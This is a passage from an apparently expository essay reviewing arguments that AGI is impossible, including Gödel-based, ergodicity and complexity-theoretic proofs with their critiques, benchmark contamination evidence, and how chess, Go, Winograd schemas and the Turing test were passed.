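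Bar-Hillel had this in mind when he said that the next example would expose an arbitrary trick for the pen sentence. In his example, a program that connects "pen" with "inkstand" correctly chooses the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrongly chooses it in "The inkstand was in the pen". The bear is the same kind of test for the octopus, because nothing like it appeared in the earlier messages.

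In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon then says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that LLMs still gave this answer even in versions where the mother had died or the surgeon was explicitly a man. The models seem to have responded to the familiar riddle without taking the changed details into account.

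However, people make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though it was Noah who built the Ark, and few would conclude that they can't reason. A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. LLMs had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" largely because they receive words in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters.

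Testers also have to decide how new an unfamiliar case must be. A familiar puzzle with the names changed may be so close to the training data that a pass shows little. But people also rely on practice and familiar wording, so they too would fail a test that demanded complete novelty. Before seeing the results, the critic needs to choose a degree of novelty that people with the ability can handle. The strongest evidence of a gap would be a failure that recurs across many new cases, that people rarely share, and that persists after the tester removes obstacles such as the splitting of words into chunks.

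A critic who accepts these terms predicts where machines will fail instead of claiming that they can't do the task. If each new generation of systems fails on fresh cases of the same kind, the gap is probably real, even if the systems handle the old cases well. If systems stop failing on fresh cases, the critic can still say that they lack real understanding, but can no longer use that lack to predict what they will be unable to do.

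## Mathematical arguments that AGI is impossible

Several authors believe they have a proof that AGI is impossible, or something close to one. Predictions that machines will fail in particular ways have to be checked against each new generation of machines, but no test result or trend in computing power could count against a sound proof. Each author combines a piece of mathematics or logic with a claim about minds, living things or human behaviour. Critics mostly accept the mathematics and dispute the claim.

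### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

J. R. Lucas's argument of 1961 turns on Gödel sentences, each of which in effect denies that its own formal system can prove it. With F for the system and G for its Gödel sentence, the argument runs roughly as follows:

- Suppose some machine is the equal of a human mathematician. The arithmetical statements it would ever put forward as true make up a formal system F.
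- By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G if F is consistent.
- The mathematician can see that G is true.
- So the mathematician can do something the machine can't, and they are not equal after all.

Lucas concluded that no machine can equal a mind, because the same reasoning applies to any machine. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later defended a version of the argument at book length, and inferred that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can carry out. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they invoke, and classifies this one as a claim that human-level language is uncomputable. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows that thought may be some form of computation, but not one that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could perform. Penrose's version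 would therefore rule out AGI on any present-day computer, but not on a future device that used the same unknown physics as the brain.

The third step goes beyond the theorem. Gödel proved only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To assert G itself, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this point in 1960, before Lucas's paper. If F sums up everything a working mathematician would ever accept, it is enormously complicated and nobody has seen it written down, so nobody can know that it is consistent.

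F may well be inconsistent. In classical logic, a single contradiction proves every sentence, including G, so Gödel's theorem does not limit what an inconsistent system can prove. Armstrong and colleagues observe that people hold inconsistent beliefs and deal with them without a complete collapse of logic. Writing in 2014, they thought AI systems tended to differ from people in this respect. Language models are like people here, since one that contradicts itself in one answer will still add correctly in the next.

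Lucas's argument therefore depends mostly on his hidden assumption that a running program resembles a consistent, logically omniscient formal system more than a person does. A computer's circuits follow exact rules, but these rules concern electrical signals and are not a list of arithmetical statements that the program treats as true. A program can follow them all and still print a false sum, make a guess or reverse an earlier answer. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a program that may make mistakes from correctly asserting G on the kind of evidence that persuades a mathematician.

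People may have the same limit. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert that very sentence. Everyone else can see that it is true, while Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, but it hardly follows that everyone else has a superior kind of mind. Even a sound version of the argument would have little bearing on AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, since very little economically valuable work involves judging one's own Gödel sentence.

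### Landgrebe and Smith on systems that no model captures

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the argument, first made in their 2022 book, that AGI is impossible because nobody can construct the mathematical models it would need. They reason that computers run algorithms and algorithms implement models, so without an adequate model of a system, no amount of computing will reproduce what the system does. They are strict materialists, and they do not object that computers are too slow.

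Landgrebe and Smith regard people and their surroundings as *complex systems*, in the technical sense that they evolve, never settle into equilibrium, respond to context, and have a constantly changing range of possible states. They think mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.

The formal core of their argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if watching one instance of it for long enough gives the same averages as looking across all possible instances at once. For a quantity X that varies over time, this means:

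long-run average of X along one history = E[X], the average of X over all possible histories

Their everyday example is a bottle of water in perfect equilibrium. Over a long enough time, each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so following one molecule gives the same picture as a snapshot of them all. This no longer holds if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

For a simple non-ergodic process they turn to a gamble described by Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is equally likely to grow by a factor of 1.5 or shrink by a factor of 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, which is a gain of 5% a round. But a player who keeps playing experiences wins and losses in succession, and one of each leaves 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum. That works out at √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. For players who start with $100:

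| Rounds played | Average wealth over all players | Wealth of the typical (median) player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | about $163 | about $59 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | about $0.52 |

The average climbs because a few very lucky players become enormously rich. After 100 rounds only about one player in seven is ahead.

Landgrebe and Smith then turn to machine learning. A developer trains a model by reducing its average error on a set of examples, and uses the result to estimate its error in use. The estimate is reliable if the training examples, the test examples and the cases that arise in use all come from one fixed distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. If cases outside that distribution later arise, even excellent results in training and testing do not guarantee that the model will handle them well. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence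 and its environment are non-ergodic and will always produce such cases. On their view, no sample of human behaviour can be adequate, and a gap between training and deployment remains however much data a developer collects.

The step from "non-ergodic" to "impossible to learn" is weak because some non-ergodic processes are easy to learn. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two numbers and a fair coin describe it completely, and a learner could work them out by watching a few hundred rounds. Another example is a process in which someone picks at random one of two biased coins, which land heads 90% and 10% of the time, and tosses it forever. This process is also non-ergodic, because the long-run share of heads will be 90% or 10%, never the 50% average across the two coins. After twenty tosses, almost anyone could tell which coin it was and predict accordingly.

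Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems. But if some non-ergodic processes are easy to learn, non-ergodicity alone cannot make the real ones unlearnable. The argument then depends on their claim that complex systems lack the recurrent patterns a model could use. Systems can have such patterns to varying degrees. Conversations and markets keep changing, but much in them recurs, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models have captured mostly correct syntax.

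A model can perform well even if nothing guarantees that it will. The atmosphere never repeats itself exactly, but meteorologists still make useful forecasts several days ahead with partial, approximate models. To match people, a machine would have to cope with change about as well as they do, which is a much lower standard than reliability in every possible future.

### Their answers to two theoretical objections

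Defenders of neural networks often appeal to *universal approximation*. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes. So if intelligent behaviour is such a function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it.

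Landgrebe and Smith accept the universal approximation theorem but point to its restrictions. It proves that a suitable network exists, but not that training on finite data will find it. It applies only to a fixed range of inputs, while new kinds of input keep appearing in the world. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt.

They are right about training, which moves the dispute from what networks can represent to what they can learn. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments reduce to claims about learning when stated precisely. Their doubt about stability is less convincing, because a function can take context and history as inputs. "What should I say next?" has no stable answer on its own, but the answer becomes much more stable when the input includes the conversation so far.

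The other objection comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed what is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, since an ordinary one cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. A brain is a finite physical system, so by this principle a computer could simulate it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that even if true it helps only someone who already has the equations and the starting state. For a brain, this would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings they constantly exchange energy and information with. They add that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history and not provide a model for predicting an open environment.

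No one is likely to build AGI by measuring every particle in a brain, so the practical objection is sound. But people use the principle to answer the claim that AGI is impossible in principle, and Landgrebe and Smith concede that their thesis allows that a brain could be simulated in principle. They deny that anyone could ever obtain the model. Their remark about single histories doesn't show that the simulation would lack general intelligence, because the person whose brain the computer copied couldn't predict an open environment either, and nobody would deny that person general intelligence.

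The argument may also rule out human learning, since people learn from a limited past and have to act in situations it did not contain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. "Without any preparation" is hard to reconcile with a long childhood and a much longer evolutionary history. More importantly, a materialist has to accept that some physical mechanism in the brain produces the response, and presumably does so without a complete mathematical model of the world. If so, coping with a non-ergodic world does not require such a model, and Landgrebe and Smith need another reason why no machine could cope.

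They say that intelligent behaviour depends on the entire system, as neurological disease and intoxication show. Partial disturbances of the brain do impair thought, but this is evidence about brains and does not show that a machine with different parts would need the same ones. Bar-Hillel's list of what a human translator needs likewise did not show what translation itself requires. An AGI under OpenAI's definition would have to do the work that people do, and it could do that work without modelling their brains. Developers of language models choose a general architecture and let training set its parameters, rather than beginning with equations for a speaker. The mathematics of ergodicity does not show how far that procedure can go.

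### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant much of what Landgrebe and Smith deny. They assume that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program which behaves like a person exists in principle. They claim to prove that nobody could find one by learning from data in a realistic time.

They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who can sample as many pairs as she likes from a distribution D. Each pair consists of a situation *s* and a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. Her data contain no noise or bias, and she may use any learning method, including methods that no one has invented yet. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no larger than some limit K, such that

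Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation *s*, so |Bₛ| ÷ |B| is the success rate of blind guessing. The number *n* is the length of a situation's description in bits, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat guessing. The margin can be tiny, provided it does not shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed *d*. For example, if half of all behaviours count as human-like, *n* is 100 and *d* is 2, then a success rate of 50.01% is enough. Dr Ingenia also needs only a similarly small probability of finding A.

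According to the theorem, no method can do this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for a problem computer scientists already consider intractable.

In that problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives samples of binary strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a small, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no small program does better than a coin toss by more than a negligible amount. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that it is intractable. Their reduction then goes as follows:

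1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So the fast method does not exist.

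Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which departs from human behaviour in exponentially many situations even if it looks impressive. They apply the same conclusion to single capacities, such as language and reasoning. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because a tractable way to make the pieces and fit them together would be a tractable way to make the whole.

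Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to a change in the meaning of D. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the second step of the reduction it is whatever efficiently samplable distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A method might work on human behaviour and fail on that distribution. Guerzhoy points out that the appendix to the proof assumes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution", which is a far stronger requirement than learning to act like a person. The proof does establish that some efficient functions are not learnable, but computer scientists have known this in outline since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

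He points out that the proof uses no fact about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" throughout with the labels in ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs) without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, though neural networks have been doing it since 2012. The same argument would also prove that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

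The logical mistake is to treat a problem as hard because it belongs to a class that is hard in general. Deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together is intractable in general, on the usual assumptions, but quick if no condition has more than two terms. Human behaviour may be one of the easier cases because it has a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Some patterns are unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards, but nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is like that.

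Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face a harder task than the idealised Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data, so the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of their task. Guerzhoy answers that the idealisation makes Dr Ingenia's task easier in some ways but harder in another, because she has to succeed on any distribution. The bound therefore does not apply to real engineers.

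The theorem is also harder to reconcile with experience because it sets such a low standard. Current language models can nearly always continue a text with a word that a person might have written, even after many pages, while blind guessing from a vocabulary of 50,000 words would usually fail. Van Rooij and colleagues count language among the capacities that no one can tractably approximate, so they can't dismiss this success as limited to a narrow task. They could correctly reply that the theorem concerns how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, and that any finite success is compatible with it. But then the theorem does not show that the situations people actually face are too complex.

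Guerzhoy does not claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he considers what a better proof would require. It would have to either define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically or identify an interesting part of that behaviour that is provably unlearnable. The part has to be interesting because no machine could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, yet nobody would count this as a gap in the machine's intelligence.

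A proof would also have to account for *inductive bias*, the built-in tendency of a learner to pick up some patterns more easily than others. Averaged over all possible problems, no learner is better than another, but a learner whose bias suits its problem can do very well. This is thought to be why convolutional networks learn easily from photographs. Children learn to behave like people from a few years of examples, with brains that evolution has prepared for that task. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find a bias that suits AGI, but no one has proved that they never will.

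In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds that arguments of this kind rely on P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems are slow to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them was an intractable problem, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt the conjecture. A less drastic conclusion is that the problem was never intractable. However, evolution is not a direct counterexample to the Ingenia theorem, because it did not work by copying samples of human behaviour. An AGI need not copy human behaviour either, just as chess programs that learn by playing against themselves win without playing like people.

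### Affordances and lists of uses

An *affordance* is something that an object or a situation allows an agent to do. A chair affords sitting, and to someone with a light bulb to change it also affords standing. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, built an argument against AGI on this idea. In outline:

- General intelligence depends on finding and exploiting new affordances.
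- The uses of an object depend on an agent's goals and circumstances, so nobody can list them all in advance.
- What nobody can list in advance, no algorithm can handle.
- So AGI is not achievable by algorithms.

They think that only organisms can exploit new affordances. Two of them, Roli and Kauffman, had already set out the biological background in *Emergence of Organisms* (2020), which acknowledges that robots can explore hostile environments, plan and learn, but calls the gap between artificial systems and the open-ended evolution of life "still huge". *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) extends the argument to how organisms pick out what is relevant to them. It argues that even the simplest organisms set their own goals and anticipate the effects of their actions, and that goals, actions and affordances continually reshape one another. It concludes that no algorithm can completely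 capture this process.

*Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, a 2022 review of robotics, takes the opposite view. It treats the insight that a familiar object could have a new use as something that must be computable from memories of facts and skills. One of its examples is a macaque that uses a rock as a hammer. The review proposes a robot that would represent objects by associating actions with the sensations they produce, and could learn from experience to recognise uses it had not been taught. The review offers only a design, without a demonstration, but the design shows what a program could use in place of a list.

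People can't list every use of a rock either. Someone who needs to drive in a nail notices that the rock is hard, heavy and easy to grip, and tries it. A program could do the same if it could judge whether an object would serve its goal. As with Bar-Hillel's facts about the world, it is an open question whether a machine can find the right use when it needs one. That may be hard, but it doesn't require a complete list.

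Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that such a program only recombines properties its designers gave it, and that a truly new affordance may depend on a property nobody has described. This answer would be weaker against a system that learns its own features from experience, since its designers never wrote those properties down. But the system would still have to find uses that people find. Asking a chatbot for unusual uses of a brick would be a poor test, because the web is full of such lists. A better test would be to give a robot unfamiliar objects and a goal it had not seen in training, and compare its performance with that of people given the same task.

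The claim about organisms' own goals is separate. A machine that finds ingenious uses for objects to pursue someone else's goals would lack what *Naturalizing relevance realization* calls natural agency, but it could still do most kinds of work. Whether it would be an AGI depends on whether the definition requires an AGI to have its own goals. Also, an algorithm may capture a process well enough even if no algorithm captures it completely.

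### What a proof can settle

A proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. No consistent formal system can prove its own Gödel sentence, and if the usual conjectures hold, no fast method can learn every pattern that a computer can generate. But mathematics alone can't show that an actual machine has to be a consistent formal system, or that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest pattern a computer could generate. When a working system does something that a valid proof appeared to forbid, the system must violate at least one of the proof's assumptions. The image classifiers do something that the Ingenia theorem, as van Rooij and colleagues interpret it, appears to forbid.

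Refuting an impossibility proof does not show that AGI is possible in practice, let alone near. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone formally proves that such a system can exist. The dispute will therefore probably depend on what working systems can do and on what counts as a counterexample.

High benchmark scores are usually offered as counterevidence, but Landgrebe and Smith discount them for a reason that follows from their main argument. A benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score shows that a model makes few errors on that distribution, but not how it would do if the distribution changed. Landgrebe and Smith regard contamination, where the test itself has entered the training data, as the extreme case.

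Their main evidence is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to fix each problem so that the project's own tests pass. Developers often quoted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset checked by people, where the best systems reached about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions. The auditors also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory, which strongly suggests that the models had seen them in training.

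Memorised answers make a model's score too high, while faulty tests that reject correct solutions make it too low. The auditors chose problems that had been difficult for a strong model, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit shows that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured ability well at the top of its range, but it does not by itself show how far the benchmark overstated ability.

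Landgrebe and Smith compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, whose designers used code that was not publicly available. Leading models scored roughly 23% on Pro at its release, while comparable models scored more than 70% on Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that Pro's designers also made the tasks longer and harder, so training-data contamination accounts for only part of the difference, and nobody knows how large a part.

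Deng and colleagues hid some of the wrong options in multiple-choice tests and found that certain commercial models could guess the missing text, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. A review of 55 studies by Nourbakhsh and colleagues concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith say that these audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence that it is impossible.

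The objection about contamination does not apply to tests whose items are new or secret, because a model can't have memorised items it has never seen. Landgrebe and Smith accept that models still perform measurably on such tests, though less well. Their objection about fixed distributions still applies, because new items may closely resemble old ones. Taken too far, though, that objection would mean no result could count against their thesis, because a critic could respond to every pass by saying that the test must have been within the training distribution.

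Landgrebe and Smith avoid this by predicting that machines will fail any test whose makers keep renewing it with non-ergodic data held back from training. In their view, a machine cannot handle text sequences that were not in its training data. Taken literally, the prediction has already failed, since almost any long question is a sequence that nobody has written before, and models answer many such questions correctly. If they mean unfamiliar kinds of problems, they need to say beforehand how unfamiliar the problems must be. Otherwise they have no principled way to dismiss results such as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, whose designers set out to make its tasks unfamiliar.

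## Four milestones that machines passed: chess, Go, Winograd schemas and the Turing test

Machines have passed several tests that researchers once thought required general intelligence. For chess, Go, the pronoun puzzles known as Winograd schemas, and Turing's imitation game, people wrote down beforehand what they thought success would take, and those predictions can now be compared with the machines that succeeded.

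### Chess

In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, their own program was the first to try to imitate how grandmasters play, and it took more than an hour for each move.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter explicitly linked chess to general intelligence. He guessed that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence", as moody as people, and might say that they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. If he was right, the ability to beat anyone at chess would be sufficient to show that a program was an AGI. Ernest Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher,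 Bach* that the forecast had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he allowed that hindsight might be misleading him.

In January 1988 a reporter asked Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered, "No way." Ten months later the program Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in California (Scientific American, 1990). Members of the Deep Thought team went on to build Deep Blue at IBM. In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov, but the match was tied after four games and Kasparov won the last two. Science Musings (1996) noted commentators' relief that brains were still superior. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½.

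Deep Blue worked mostly by looking ahead. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on, following critical lines further than the rest. It then scored the positions it reached with a formula that engineers and grandmasters had tuned, using features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The program worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would choose its best move. According to the Washington Examiner, it made 200 million calculations a second.

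The program could also skip most of the possibilities by using a rule called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose it has found a move that guarantees it a score of at least +1. It then considers a different move and finds a reply that would leave it at −3. It can discard that move without looking at any other replies, because the opponent can already hold it to −3 or worse. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* lists Newell and Simon among several people who invented the rule independently. Both had hoped that chess would lead to the core of human thinking, but their rule helped programs play chess without it.

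Deep Blue could only play chess, because IBM's engineers had built the rules into its chips and its scoring formula was useless for any other game. Its search method, alpha-beta search, also works for other two-player games in which both players can see the whole position, such as checkers, but someone has to supply a new scoring formula for each game.

Hofstadter abandoned his forecast before Kasparov lost a match. After the first game of Kasparov's 1996 match against Deep Blue, he told a reporter, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. Kasparov, by contrast, described a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue in the same game as an extremely human move, in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. Hofstadter later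 complained, according to Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, that Deep Blue's play revealed nothing about how people play chess or how Kasparov sees a board. By that standard, Deep Blue was the machine Newell, Shaw and Simon had hoped for, but it did not provide the insight they expected.

### Go

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research whom the Chess Programming Wiki quotes, pointed out that chess programs rely on the limited branching of the game. A chess position allows about 35 legal moves on average, and a Go position about 250. To look six moves ahead, counting both players' moves and without pruning, a program has to examine

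- 35⁶ ≈ 1.8 billion positions in chess
- 250⁶ ≈ 244 trillion positions in Go

At 200 million positions a second, searching every line of play six moves ahead (three by each player) would take about nine seconds for chess and two weeks for Go. Nobody could write a good formula for scoring Go positions either. The stones are all alike, and each one's value depends on patterns across the whole board, which strong players judge by intuition they can't reduce to rules.

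In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, perhaps longer. George Johnson, who wrote the article, suggested that such a win would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. Specialists expected a shorter wait but were still surprised by how soon the win came. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take another ten years.

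It took two. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. DeepMind's researchers built it in stages:

1. They trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, so that it could predict the move a person would make. It guessed right 57% of the time.
2. They improved this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself.
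3. They used the resulting games to train another network to estimate, from a position alone, who would win.
4. During a game, AlphaGo searched ahead, using the move-predicting network to pick out a few promising moves and the winner-predicting network, along with fast simulated games, to judge where they led.

AlphaGo's networks used examples to learn the judgement that nobody could write down as rules. They also kept the search small. In an earlier match against the European champion Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

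AlphaGo could only play Go, but its method transferred to other games much better than Deep Blue's. In 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, which used one learning procedure to master Go, chess and the Japanese board game shogi, starting from the rules and playing against itself. This partly answers ARC Prize's complaint that researchers had to design a new system for every game. However, AlphaZero needed separate training for each game, and unlike most work, all three games have fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear winner.

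Programs of this type also had a weakness that nobody noticed for years. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games. It won partly by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger that a competent amateur would see. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, learned the trick and beat a KataGo bot in 14 games out of 15. So a program could beat a Go champion without having every ability that people use to play Go.

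### Why human difficulty misled the forecasters

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Because of this mismatch, which became known as Moravec's paradox, the difficulty of chess and Go for people was weak evidence that a machine would need general intelligence to master them. The games had looked like good milestones because people need years of study to master them, and masters tend to seem clever in general.

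Moravec explained this by evolution. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection gave people large, efficient machinery for seeing, grasping and moving, which runs outside awareness. Abstract reasoning is recent by comparison, and people do it slowly, with brains that evolved mostly for other purposes. So a task may feel hard only because human brains are badly equipped for it. Deep Blue and AlphaGo computed their moves, but a person had to make them on the board.

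The paradox is more useful as a warning that human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty than as a way to predict which tasks will be hard for machines. Machines have since learned to recognise faces and transcribe speech, which people do without effort, and some problems are hard for both people and machines. Nobody calls these cases a paradox, so the examples that come to mind are a biased sample. One response to the warning would be to choose a milestone that people find easy.

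### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, an AI researcher in Toronto, did that when he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, in work dating from 2010 and 2011. He named it after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on language understanding. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give its history. Levesque's own best-known schema begins:

*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.*

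In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Nothing else in the sentence has changed, so a reader can't use grammar to choose between the two nouns. The reader seems to need to know that a thing may fail to go into a container because the thing is too big or because the container is too small.

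Pairing the sentences defeats many shortcuts. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun picks the suitcase both times, so it gets the "small" sentence right and the "large" one wrong. The testers use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program with such a rule should score 50%, the same as a coin toss. Levesque also excluded pairs that could be solved from word meanings or common associations. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic" is unsuitable because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so "fast" is also unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

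Levesque thought this would be a better test of understanding than Turing's. It needed no judge whom a chatbot could charm or distract, anyone could mark it, and access to a huge collection of English text might not help much. The challenge's developers believed that a machine able to solve such schemas would have common sense and a way to acquire more. For several years, the scores were consistent with this belief.

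| Date | Best result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 related pronoun problems, at the only competition |
| 2018 | 57.1% | original collection, 285 sentences |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | the first 273 of those sentences |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | the same 273 sentences |

People score around 95% on Winograd schemas. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) describes the 2018 system as the first to do better than chance on the original collection. By 2019, the language model RoBERTa had come close to the human level, after researchers trained it further on sentences of the same kind written by paid online workers.

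Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 sentences were faulty because they could be solved by association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. Association is enough here because people usually repair roofs and remove trees. But these flaws can't account for much of the 2019 score of 90.1%, which means about 246 correct answers. Even if the model got all 37 faulty sentences right, it also got about 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%.

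Elazar and colleagues offered a broader explanation in 2021, blaming lenient scoring, remaining clues in the items, and knowledge that the models had acquired from their enormous training texts. When they corrected for these, existing models performed considerably worse. Kocijan and colleagues add that the schemas covered common sense unevenly. For instance, only one involved reasoning about what somebody knows of another person's beliefs. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for that choice.

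Several people had predicted this. In February 2011 Hofstadter, perhaps having learned from chess, wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce clever engineering tricks for one narrow kind of sentence but no progress on the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and the first system to do much better than chance did come from a graduate student, Vid Kocijan.

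Kocijan's co-authors include Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to create the challenge. They acknowledge that they were wrong to assume a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to because people use it to do so. They conclude that solving schemas is no substitute for a test of common sense, let alone of intelligence.

The winning method was still much more general than Deep Blue's. Nobody had designed RoBERTa specifically for pronouns, and later models of the same broad family write programs, translate and answer questions on most subjects. Kocijan and colleagues doubted that success on the schemas was even progress towards reliable common sense. In hindsight that seems too harsh, because the sudden jump in 2019 was a fair sign that training on large amounts of text would greatly improve how machines handle language, though it was not the proof of common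 sense that the schemas' designers had wanted.

### The Turing test

In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, computers with a storage of around 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as a forecast of a 30% pass rate by 2000. By then computers had that much storage (10⁹ binary digits is 125 megabytes), but no program could converse that well.

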